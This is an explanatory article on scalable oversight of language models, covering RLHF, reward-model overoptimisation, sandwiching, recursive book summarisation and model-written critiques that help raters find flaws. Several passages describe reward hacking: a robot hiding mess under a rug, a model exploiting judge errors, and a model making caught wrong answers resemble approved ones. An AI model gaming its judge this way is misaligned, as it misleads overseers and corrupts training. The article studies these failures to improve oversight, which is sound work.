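# Scalable oversight of language models: can weaker judges supervise stronger models? The evidence from summarisation and code review

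## What does it mean to supervise a model that is better at the task than you are?

Scalable oversight is AI safety research on how to give a model accurate feedback on tasks that its overseers find hard to evaluate directly. Language models learn much of their behaviour from verdicts on their output, and companies rely on the same kind of verdict to decide whether a model is ready for use. The judge is the person or model that gives the verdict. A judge is weak when it is less able at the task than the model it judges. Examples are a reader who approves a fluent summary of a book they have not read, and a junior programmer who approves a change to a system that only its author understands.

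### How ratings become training

The standard way to turn verdicts into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version with which OpenAI made InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt, between four and nine at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36 comparisons). From these pairs a second network, the reward model, learned to give any answer a single score. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training made this quantity as small as possible:

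−log σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a contractor would prefer y₁. In the last stage, the language model wrote answers to another set of prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores. A penalty discouraged the language model from drifting far from the starting model.

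With this method, a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model gave answers that raters preferred to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. But the method has no answer key for checking the contractors' judgments. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models predicted the choices of the contractors who trained them about 72% of the time. In the last stage, the reward model, not a person, scores the answers. If the contractors tend to misjudge some kind of answer, the reward model learns to misjudge it too.

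Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF, replaces human ratings with a model's. The best-known early example is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method in which a model rates answers against a list of written principles. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes such principles as a partial substitute for continuous human judgement. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues noted in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) that Constitutional AI still began with a round of RLHF. A model's ratings are cheap, but the model can be a weak judge too.

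A few mistaken ratings might seem tolerable, and for a judge who only spot-checks finished work they often are. Training is less forgiving, because it searches for whatever scores well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the damage with a synthetic set-up. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the human raters, so that its score counted as the truth. The researchers had it label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and then optimised a language model against a proxy while they tracked the gold score. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score went on climbing. Where the optimisation consisted of sampling n answers and keeping the one the proxy liked best, the gold score followed a simple curve:

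R(d) = d(α − βd)

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from the original model's, and the researchers fitted the constants α and β to the data. On this formula the true gain peaks at d = α/2β and falls to zero at twice that distance. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The decline past the peak is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In AI training this is usually called reward hacking, which means gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of doing the task better.

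Collecting more ratings helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ran a larger version of the experiment, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The attainable gain grew roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence from the starting model. If K is not the limiting term, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the attainable gain by only about 40%.

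Both experiments also favoured the judge, since the ratings came from the same model that defined the ground truth. A weak judge's errors are likely to cluster on the answers it does not understand, and more of these ratings produce a closer copy of the judge, including its errors. Experiments with people have since found that training on human approval can make a model's mistakes harder for people to spot.

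### Too little time, or too little skill

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) named the problem in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They were worried about how much time good evaluation takes. Their running example was an office-cleaning robot. A user could judge the cleaning well by inspecting the room for a few hours, but nobody can do that for every training attempt, so the robot has to learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot that hides the mess under the rug does well on that signal. The researchers proposed ways to train the robot with few careful judgements. For instance, it might see its true reward on only a fraction of attempts, or ask for it where the answer would be most informative, and learn which of the easier signals predict that reward.

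All of this assumes that the expensive inspection would show whether the model did the task well. Six years later, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, dropped that assumption and defined the problem as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". Burns and colleagues gave the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. People could not reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

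Current work often covers both versions of the problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, describes supervision as scarce, limited or less capable than the system being supervised. But the two versions need different remedies, because more hours and staff help a lot when supervisors lack time and much less when they lack skill. The methods also remain largely confined to research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which presents both the 2016 and 2022 definitions, reports no documented case of a frontier laboratory using such oversight protocols in production.

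### Is checking easier than doing?

Most of the remedies assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. A diner, for example, can judge a meal without being able to cook it. If the assumption holds, people can train models to do things that they could not do themselves. Leike, Krueger and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), and Leike called it a common theme of scalable oversight in a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

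Leike and colleagues also named an exception, the bare yes-or-no answer, which takes as much work to check as to produce. They proposed requiring an explanation along with the answer, because an explanation is typically easier to evaluate than to produce. They also proposed using models trained this way to help people evaluate the next, more capable model.

Cryptography is a harder counterexample to the assumption that evaluating work is easier than producing it, since encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. The example came up in Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where he said the question was whether the assumption fails for the tasks people care about. He claimed that it holds for academic research, including alignment research. This is an empirical claim, and the assumption may hold for some tasks but not others. For example, finding a subtle flaw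 in a long program can take longer than writing the program.

Critiques apply the same assumption a second time. A critique is a written comment that points out a flaw, so a person judging it has to check one claim about one place instead of searching the whole answer for anything that might be wrong. If a critic reports that line 412 of a program fails on an empty list, the reviewer need only read line 412. Other forms of assistance from a model follow the same logic, including splitting a task into smaller pieces and debate, in which two models argue against each other before the judge and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) compared how well a model writes answers, tells good ones from bad, and criticises them. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has the weak model write critiques and the strong model learn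 from them, on the hypothesis that criticising demands less of a supervisor than labelling or judging the full task.

The argument for critiques has gaps. A judge who has confirmed one flaw still knows nothing about the rest of the answer, and if no critic mentions the flaw that matters, the judge can easily mistake their silence for approval. Critics also report flaws that do not exist, and a weak judge may be unable to tell. In December 2022, Leike wrote in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that helping human evaluators had turned out easier than he had expected, and he suggested that the raters may not have been very careful. If so, careful raters would benefit less, and we could learn little from the result about flaws that a judge cannot see however hard they look.

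### How to score a judge

Testing whether assistance works requires scoring the judge against ground truth, an independent standard of correctness such as an answer key or a full test suite. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and the judge accepts 40% of the wrong answers and 90% of the right ones.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
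| Wrong answers | 120 | 180 | 300 |
| Total | 750 | 250 | 1,000 |

The 120 wrong answers that the judge accepts (false positives) make up 16% of all accepted answers. That percentage matters most to anyone who uses those answers. The judge has cut the error rate from 30% to 16%, which is useful but still far from safe.

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct, here (630 + 180) / 1,000 = 0.81. A judge who accepted every answer without reading it would score 0.70. If only 50 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, accepting everything would score 0.95, while the judge in the example, with the same ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, would score 0.885. Accuracy depends heavily on how many answers are wrong, so accuracy figures from two different experiments can rarely be compared.

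Researchers therefore use measures that give weight to both kinds of answer:

- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Here it is (0.90 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.75. The rubber stamp gets 0.50 whatever the mix of answers.
- **Macro-F1** starts from precision (how often a verdict is correct when the judge gives it) and recall (how many of the cases that deserve the verdict receive it). F1 is their harmonic mean. For the verdict "right", precision is 0.84 and recall 0.90, so F1 is about 0.87. For "wrong", they are 0.72 and 0.60, so F1 is about 0.65. The average of the two is about 0.76, against 0.41 for the rubber stamp.
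- **The Matthews correlation** is the correlation between verdicts and truth, from −1 through 0 (no better than chance) to 1. Here it is (630 × 180 − 120 × 70) / √(750 × 250 × 700 × 300), or about 0.53. By convention the rubber stamp gets 0.

The 40% false positive rate can have more than one cause. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check passes a false claim from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Better tests would reduce the first kind of error, and training and patience would reduce the second.

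All of these scores change once the judge's approval becomes a reward. In the example, the model earns approval for 750 answers. It could earn more by getting more answers right, or by making the 180 wrong answers that the judge caught look like the 120 that got through. In the extreme case where the model does only the latter and succeeds every time, the judge accepts 930 answers, but the number of correct ones stays the same. The share of errors among accepted answers doubles to 32%, and the judge's accuracy drops from 0.81 to 0.63.

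One more measure puts a method's result on a scale between a bad outcome and a good one. Burns and colleagues introduced performance gap recovered for experiments in which a small model labels examples and a large model trains on the labels. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes it out:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

"Weak" is the small model's own score, "weak-to-strong" is the large model's score after training on the small model's labels, and "strong ceiling" is the large model's score after training on correct labels. The ratio is 0 if the large model ends up no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. The same ratio can describe assistance. If a judge is right 60% of the time alone and 75% with help, and experts are right 90% of the time, the help has recovered half the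 gap between the unaided judge and the experts. When the baseline and the ceiling are close together, a point or two of noise can change the ratio a lot.

### Sandwiching

When a model outperforms its judge, researchers can tell whether the oversight worked only if somebody else knows the right answers. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable. This kind of experiment is called sandwiching. The less capable group, with whatever help the researchers can devise, tries to reproduce the judgements of the more capable group. For example, people who cannot code might supervise a coding model, or people who know only English might supervise a model that translates between English and French. Cotra expected the help to include using models to explain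 technical terms or find sources, splitting the work among many people, and training the raters better. The more capable group withholds its answers until the scoring, because people overseeing a superhuman model would have no experts to ask.

In a comment on *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, a reader compared the set-up to a business owner who needs a contract and a lawyer who does not know what the owner wants. The reader argued that people have faced this problem for centuries without finding a good solution, and that the most likely failure is a product that looks good to its supervisors but isn't. Cotra agreed that this was a major problem to watch for and endorsed the reader's demand that the experts stay out of training entirely.

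Bowman and colleagues, at Anthropic, ran the first experiment on this pattern, in a relaxed form. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and answer keys replaced live experts. The model was a language model with 52 billion parameters, and the researchers expected it to make frequent mistakes. One of the two tasks came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions taken largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams.

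The other task used QuALITY, a reading test that many later oversight experiments reuse. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built it from 381 texts, mostly science fiction stories and magazine articles, averaging about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Writers who had read a whole text composed multiple-choice questions about it. Other people then had 45 seconds to try each question, with the text in view for 40 of those seconds. The questions that most of them got wrong, 3,360 of the 6,737, form a subset named HARD. Readers without a time limit, answering by majority vote, were right 93.5% of the time. QuALITY is useful for oversight research because an experimenter can turn any competent reader into a weak judge by withholding the text or the time to read it. Bowman and colleagues gave their participants five minutes per question, for stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

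Five people worked on each task, and each answered 100 questions with the assistant and a different 100 without it. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| | MMLU | QuALITY, 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Four people alone, weighted vote | 66.0 | 50.0 |
| Model alone | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| One person with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
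| Four people with the model, weighted vote | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using an unreliable assistant scored higher than either people or the model alone, beating even the model's best prompting method by about ten points. Chatting with the assistant closed about 55% of the gap between one unaided person and experts on MMLU, and 63% on QuALITY. The participants' notes explain some of the gain. On MMLU they learned to trust the assistant's facts and distrust its arithmetic. They also asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation each time to expose inconsistencies. On QuALITY they asked for quotations and looked them up in the story.

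On MMLU, participants went from mildly underconfident to overconfident when they used the assistant. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose only from 57% to 75%. When the combined vote reached 99%, the highest confidence the scale allowed, the answer was right 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Some participants accepted plausible but false claims because they did not know the subject well enough to object. For oversight, this overconfidence may matter more than the average score, since a judge has to know which verdicts to rely on.

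Bowman and colleagues said that they had not fully implemented sandwiching. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, which no overseer of a superhuman model could have, although accuracy improved by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the assisted work. They also left out one participant per task, who scored too well without help to count as a weak judge (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY), leaving four people per task. The assistant was a 2022 model, and newer models have since reached the expert estimate on MMLU, so they no longer fall between non-experts and experts on that test.

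The judge also faces a different limitation in each task, lacking time on QuALITY and knowledge on MMLU. A good quotation can lead a QuALITY judge straight to the evidence in the story, but an MMLU judge is allowed no outside sources and must rely on the assistant. Individual participants gained 28 points from the assistant on QuALITY and 18 on MMLU. Two tasks and eight people are too few to establish the reason, but the difference is consistent with assistance working best where the judge can check it.

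## Can people judge the summary of a book they have not read?

Anyone can judge the summary of a short text by reading the text first. In 2020 a team at OpenAI relied on this when it used RLHF to train a model to summarise Reddit posts. Judges preferred the model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries and to those of much larger models trained only to imitate people. The model even summarised news articles almost as well as human writers, without any training on news. The Reddit references were easy to improve on, though, because they were often poor summaries of the original post, as Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) noted in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*.

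The method fails when the text is a novel. Wu and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that their raters needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book, and over an hour more to write a summary of it. In the time raters would need to produce 100,000 labels for short passages, they could have covered at most 2,000 books. As with the QuALITY stories, the judge is limited by time rather than skill. A judge who has not read the book can tell whether a summary is clear and plausible, but not whether it is accurate.

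### Building a hard judgement out of easy ones

Task decomposition means splitting a task that is too big for the judge into pieces the judge can handle. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) turned this into a training method called iterated amplification. A person facing a question too hard to answer alone breaks it into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer by itself, which makes it a better assistant for the next round.

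At the start X answers at random, so it can learn to answer only the questions H can answer unaided. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use it to help with questions one step harder, and so on. The method depends on H and X together doing better than X alone at every stage, which requires hard questions to have useful subquestions.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic puzzles. In one, the model was given a rule for shuffling 64 items and had to work out where an item would be after up to 64 shuffles. A natural way to split the question is to ask where the item is after 32 shuffles, then where an item starting from that position is after 32 more. The model learned the puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct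 answers. But a hand-written program, not a person, split the questions, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments gave no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks.

### Summarising a book in pieces

Wu and colleagues brought in real raters and a task that people care about. They kept the splitting automatic, because a book is easy to cut up: summarise short passages, then summarise the summaries, and continue until one summary remains. An average book produced a tree like this:

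| Level | Text to summarise | Longest summary allowed | Number per book |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 tokens of the book | 128 tokens | about 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 192 tokens | about 20 |
| 2 | up to 8 summaries from level 1 | 384 tokens | a few |
| 3 | the summaries from level 2 | 384 tokens | 1 |

The models were versions of GPT-3 with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. They could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, so they could not have read a whole book at once. Along with each text, the model received as many summaries of earlier parts as would fit.

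Training worked the same way at every point in the tree. The best model so far summarised everything below that point, so the rater had only a short text to read. As is usual in RLHF, raters first wrote summaries for the model to imitate and later chose the better of two that it had written. For a passage of the book itself, a rater spent about two and a half minutes reading, then four minutes writing a summary or a minute and a half comparing two. These times fit the assumption behind scalable oversight that comparing is quicker than writing.

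Raters looked for accuracy, coherence and coverage of the important points. Higher in the tree, they also looked for larger themes instead of a series of events. But they judged each summary only against the text that the model had received. At level 1 and above, this text was made up of other summaries, so a rater could follow the instructions and still approve a faithful summary of a false one. Wu and colleagues thought that letting raters go back to the book might have reduced the build-up of errors. They decided against it because their models could read so little at once and because it would have complicated the raters' work.

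### What readers of the books thought

For the final test, Wu and colleagues took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which the models had seen. Two raters read each book, wrote their own summaries, and scored the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. Slightly more than 5% of the best 175-billion-parameter model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. OpenAI's *Summarizing books with human feedback* (2021) reports an average score of about 6 for human-written summaries. The model sometimes reached human quality, but its average score was far lower.

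Reinforcement learning on comparisons clearly beat imitation in the larger model, but feedback from high in the tree helped much less. A version trained only on the opening 10 to 13 passages of each book and a single summary of their summaries did about as well as versions trained on the whole tree. The last full-tree model did worse than the one before it, and the researchers could not establish why. One possible cause was noisy judgements, since raters agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were less coherent. This is a weakness in the evidence for decomposition, because the judgements near the top of the tree are the ones that stand in for reading a whole book, and adding more of them brought no measurable gain.

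Two automatic tests gave mixed results. On BookSum, a collection of books with reference summaries, the large models beat earlier systems by three to four points on ROUGE, a measure of overlapping words. The researchers submitted summaries from one level below the top because the final ones were much shorter than the references. On NarrativeQA, a separate model answered questions about a book from the summaries alone. It scored 21.6 on one version of ROUGE with summaries from that level and 18.5 with a final summary, while the best earlier system, which searched the book for relevant passages, scored 32.0. OpenAI initially made a stronger claim about the NarrativeQA result and corrected it after learning of the better system.

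### What disappears on the way up

Readers scored the whole-book summaries lower than raters scored the summaries at any single level. Wu and colleagues attribute this to accumulated errors. Suppose each of the four levels of summarising gets one in ten of its points wrong, and no later level corrects a mistake. A rater who checks any one level finds it 90% accurate, but only 0.9⁴, or about 66%, of the points in the final summary are right.

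Some of these errors occur because the model lacks context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks the heroine for her hand, and the surrounding chapter makes clear that he wants a dance. The model saw only the passage and reported a marriage proposal. Decomposition at least lets a judge who doubts the proposal trace it down the tree of summaries to the original text.

Omissions are harder to catch. Take an invented detective novel in which passage 12 describes a dinner. Two brothers quarrel about a will, and the family doctor pours the tea with his left hand. The model offers two summaries:

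- "At dinner, the brothers quarrel about the will."
- "At dinner, the brothers quarrel about the will. The doctor pours tea with his left hand."

The rater picks the first, because the instructions penalise trivial details, and the reward model learns to prefer summaries like it. In passage 180, the inspector proves that the murderer was left-handed and arrests the doctor. The model summarising this passage can look back at earlier summaries, but they no longer mention the tea. The final summary reports the arrest without the clue that explains it, or perhaps attributes it to the quarrel. This can happen even though every rater chose correctly, because no rater saw both passages.

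A small experiment by Wu and colleagues suggests that much of this loss comes from not knowing in advance what will matter. They took 100 questions from NarrativeQA and rebuilt the summary tree for each one, including the question at every step. By their count, the final summaries contained correct answers to 29 of the questions, compared with 10 for the ordinary summaries. But this method requires someone to know the right question before summarising starts and to run a separate pass through the book for each question.

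The tree also could not capture a theme that no single passage states, such as a resentment that grows through dozens of slights, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. The raters often complained that summaries missed the essence of a book and gave disconnected events. One summary of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* did not mention that he became president.

### Models that read the whole book

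Models can now summarise a novel without first summarising its parts. *Attention Flows* (2026) gave 150 whole novels, the longest 488,101 tokens, to nine models that could each read more than 500,000 tokens at once. A model that reads the whole book can connect events that are far apart in it, but a judge still needs 12 hours to read the book and no longer has intermediate summaries to consult.

Where people still merge summaries, going back to the source seems to help, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, warned that repeated merging can amplify a model's false statements. They supplied passages from the original at each merge, for 194 recent books and 151 sets of American court documents. With Meta's Llama 3.1 models, this nearly always beat both merging without the passages and summarising the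 whole text at once. The most consistent version kept the summaries and added key sentences from the source as evidence. Replacing the summaries with source passages raised one accuracy score for books by about ten points, but that score compares a summary with the source, so it may favour copied wording. All the scores were automatic, so the experiment does not show whether a human judge would have noticed the difference.

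### Checking one claim at a time

A judge can also split the summary, rather than the book, into claims and check each one separately. This helps even when the source is short enough to read. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) examined four collections of summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the source. Under a strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful. If one sentence in three is unsupported, the summary scores 0 under this rule, but 0.67 if its sentence scores are averaged.

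Zhang and colleagues had five models rate every sentence and tested which of the two scores better predicted the human labels. The average predicted them better with all five models on two collections, and with three of the five on the others. A model's false alarm distorts the strict score more than the average, so the researchers also checked the models by hand and found their error rates low enough for the comparison to hold. In some summaries that people had approved, all five models had flagged the same sentence. An annotator checked 78 of these flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unsupported. The summaries averaged between two and eight sentences, and the bias may well be worse for a summary of a whole novel.

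In *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) checked book summaries claim by claim. To save reading time, they hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 new novels for pleasure. GPT-4 broke 130 model-written summaries into 3,158 claims, and the readers checked each claim with the book at hand. Even so, checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours. The readers rated about 70% to 90% of the claims as faithful, depending on which model wrote the summary, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was the most accurate.

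About half of the false claims required indirect reasoning to refute, because no passage contradicted them outright. Some readers said the only proper citation for a claim about theme or style would be the entire book. Kim and colleagues also tried to automate the checking. Their best checker, Claude 3 Opus given the whole book, had an F1 of only 58% on false claims, though it did better than GPT-4 Turbo given passages picked out by a search program. *LongNovel* (2026), a newer test that uses stretches of novels up to about 100,000 tokens long, also treats finding errors as a matter of comparing chapters, not looking up single facts.

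Another experiment seems at first to point the other way. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, cut 16 novels into chunks of 4,000 tokens and wrote questions about each chunk. Models read the whole novel and answered each question with a short summary. Various checkers then decided whether sentences in these summaries were true to the source, and the researchers compared the verdicts with those of three experts:

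| Checker | Text it consulted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | whole novel | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | the relevant chunk | 64.3% |
| Crowd workers, majority of three | the relevant chunk | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | the relevant chunk | 91.6% |

GPT-4o was a far better judge when Deng and colleagues showed it a short text, but they knew which chunk to show because they had written each question from it. The search program that Kim and colleagues used had no such information, and the evidence for many of their claims was scattered through the book. Splitting a summary into claims therefore solves only part of the problem, because the judge must also find the evidence for each claim.

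The summaries included 76% to 95% of the central themes that the researchers had listed but only 11% to 38% of the specific facts. The checker rated about half of the sentences by Llama 3.1 8B as faithful. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports faithfulness of 79% to 87%, measured with a related checker, for the same model's summaries of Wikipedia texts of up to 8,000 tokens. Some of the gap may come from true sentences that were marked unfaithful because their evidence lay outside the chosen chunk. The models in both experiments date from 2024, and current ones probably do better.

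The averaging bias also occurs within single sentences. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes a recurring error in which a checker treats a statement with several parts as one claim and accepts it on evidence for only some of them.

A model can also help people check a summary sentence by sentence. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes crowd workers who saw a model's arguments for and against each sentence, with pointers to the relevant lines of the source. Their labels were 92.8% accurate as judged by two experts, compared with 80.1% in an earlier collection. The two collections differed in other ways, so the arguments may not explain the whole difference. The documents were also much shorter than books.

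Checking the claims in a summary, however carefully, does not reveal what the summary leaves out. Kim and colleagues found that readers often complained of omissions, and every model they tested left out important events, details or themes. To notice an omission, a judge needs to have read the book or to get a critique from a model that has.

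## Do model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries?

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI asked contractors to list everything wrong with summaries of texts short enough to read in full within minutes. They showed some contractors flaws that a model had suggested, and those contractors listed about 50% more flaws than the others. It is much less clear whether they also became better judges of the summaries.

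### The experiment

Each summary answered a question about one aspect of a text. In one example, the text described a quiet king who took the narrator on adventures, and only its last words showed that he was a character in the video game Minecraft. The question was about the story's setting, and the answer described a medieval kingdom. The critique was that the answer should mention the video game.

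Contractors wrote more than 6,000 such questions and answers for over 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and the web. They also criticised the model's answers and judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. Saunders and colleagues then trained a single model to imitate all of this work. It could write a summary, criticise it, and predict whether a contractor would find the critique helpful. This prediction, the helpfulness score, ran from 0 to 1:

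helpfulness score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

P(yes) and P(no) are the probabilities that the model assigned to the two possible verdicts on the critique.

The passages in the experiment were between 2,048 and 3,840 tokens long. This was longer than the training passages, because the researchers wanted a task where help would make more difference. Each question had three answers:

- one by the same model that wrote the critiques
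- one by a contractor who tried to answer well
- one by the same contractor with a serious, deliberate flaw that readers would struggle to find

To plant a flaw, the contractor might contradict something the passage only implies, or leave out an important detail that is easy to overlook. The contractor also wrote down what the flaw was.

Six raters worked on each question, none of whom had seen the passage before. Two reviewed each of the three answers, one with suggested critiques and one without. Raters were told to list as many flaws as they could but to read only as much of the passage as they needed. They had no time limit. Those with help saw up to eight critiques, ranked by helpfulness score, along with the scores. They could adopt a critique with one click and then edit it. Every rater also recorded how severe each flaw was and rated the answer from 1 to 7.

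### More flaws, mostly small ones

Raters with help found more flaws in all three kinds of answer. These are the main results:

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written answers in which the rater found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of model-written answers | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Share of critiques that were valid, misleading answers | 73% | 71% |
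| Valid critiques per misleading answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The critiques added little time to the task. In an earlier trial, unassisted raters spent 6.3 minutes on an answer and found 0.74 flaws. Raters with four critiques spent 5.8 minutes and found 1.06, and raters with eight spent 6.3 minutes and found 1.31. The researchers also tried adding quotations from the passage to each critique. Raters then finished a little under a minute sooner but found no more flaws. Highlighting the words that a critique shared with the passage saved almost as much time.

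Assisted raters edited only 15.3% of the model-written critiques they adopted. They adopted about as many critiques as unassisted raters wrote, but their total was only about 50% higher than the unassisted raters' total, so they must have written roughly half as many of their own. Some probably clicked on a suggestion instead of typing out a flaw they had already seen, and others may have searched less.

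Most of the additional flaws were minor, and most were omissions, though raters also found more major errors and more inaccuracies. Some critiques in the released data were trivial. One answer, about the US politician Mike Pompeo's view of human rights, misspelled "principles" as "principals", and the model produced five different critiques that were all about that word. The helpfulness score predicted whether a person would find a critique helpful, and a correct but trivial critique could score very well. For an answer about the coronavirus, a complaint that the last sentence was irrelevant scored 0.89, while a critique that caught a false claim about a Navy hospital ship scored 0.78.

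The critic was trained on critiques by the same pool of contractors it was now helping, so it was unlikely to raise a point that none of them could have thought of. Saunders and colleagues describe the effect as getting their contractors to be more careful, which fits Leike's suspicion about the raters. The task took people at most about ten minutes, and they could have checked every suggestion against the passage, so the result is little evidence of whether critiques would help a judge who lacks the knowledge to recognise a flaw.

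### Did raters accept every suggestion?

A rater who accepted every suggestion without checking it would also list more flaws. Ordinary summaries had no answer key, and a misleading critique of a good summary can look just like a sound critique of a bad one. The planted flaws in the misleading answers provided some ground truth. The contractors who had written those answers marked which of the raters' critiques identified the planted flaw and judged whether the others were valid.

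Raters in the experiment probably rejected some of the model's poor suggestions. In a separate test, people found the model's critiques helpful substantially less often than human-written ones, so accepting every suggestion would probably have lowered the share of valid critiques. That share barely moved, from 73% to 71%. The rise in planted flaws found, from 27% to 45%, is also hard to explain by raters accepting suggestions without checking them. Each figure has a standard error of five points, so the difference is about two and a half times its standard error. This is fairly strong evidence of a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

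The share of valid critiques stayed constant as the total grew, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading answer based on the published figures. An editor can ignore a false alarm with little harm, but in training, a false alarm can lower the score of a good answer.

Raters who saw the model's suggestions still missed 55% of the planted flaws, even though they were told to take enough time to be thorough. The suggestions also did little to help them notice other flaws. The number of valid critiques that made a new point rose only from 0.18 to 0.24 per answer, well within the margin of error.

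People wrote both the planted flaws and the critiques used to train the model. A model that has learned to satisfy raters may make errors that look quite different from the planted ones. The critic had only learned to imitate people and had never been rewarded for persuading them. If it had been, raters might have found its critiques harder to filter. Saunders and colleagues released the suggestions, the raters' critiques and ratings, the planted flaws and their training data, so other researchers can examine individual cases.

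### From finding flaws to choosing the better answer

Saunders and colleagues first tested whether critiques help people choose the better of two answers, the task that RLHF usually relies on. They took the combined judgement of five unassisted raters as ground truth and checked whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement. Model-written critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been noise, although raters worked faster. Measuring the effect properly would have taken far more labels, so the team switched to finding flaws, where they expected the benefit of help to be easiest to measure.

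The well-known positive result therefore comes from the second task the researchers tried, although the first was closer to what training requires. The success of the human-written critiques suggests that the format can work and that the model's critiques in 2022 were not yet good enough. Critique models have improved a great deal since then, so a repeat of the first task might well succeed today.

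The ground truth may also have hidden some of the benefit. Suppose each unassisted rater has a 27% chance of noticing a flaw, as with the planted ones. If the five raters work independently, three or more will notice it only about 13% of the time. An assisted rater who spots such a flaw and votes accordingly could easily disagree with the group, and the better judgement would then count as a mistake.

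A more basic problem is that a critic can find minor flaws and miss serious ones, so finding more flaws might not lead to better choices. Suppose summary A contains two spelling mistakes and summary B gets the main event wrong. A rater who notices nothing has an even chance of choosing the better one. If the critic points out only the spelling mistakes, the rater will choose B, and correct critiques will have made the judgement worse. Zhang and colleagues found that people tend to accept a summary when most of its sentences are right, so a rater who learns of the serious error may still forgive it.

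Critiques lowered the average rating from 5.6 to 4.9, which shows that they changed the raters' opinions but not that they would improve a reward model. A reward model learns from differences between answers, so it learns nothing new if critiques lower every rating by the same amount. To improve it, critiques have to lower the ratings of worse answers more than those of better ones.

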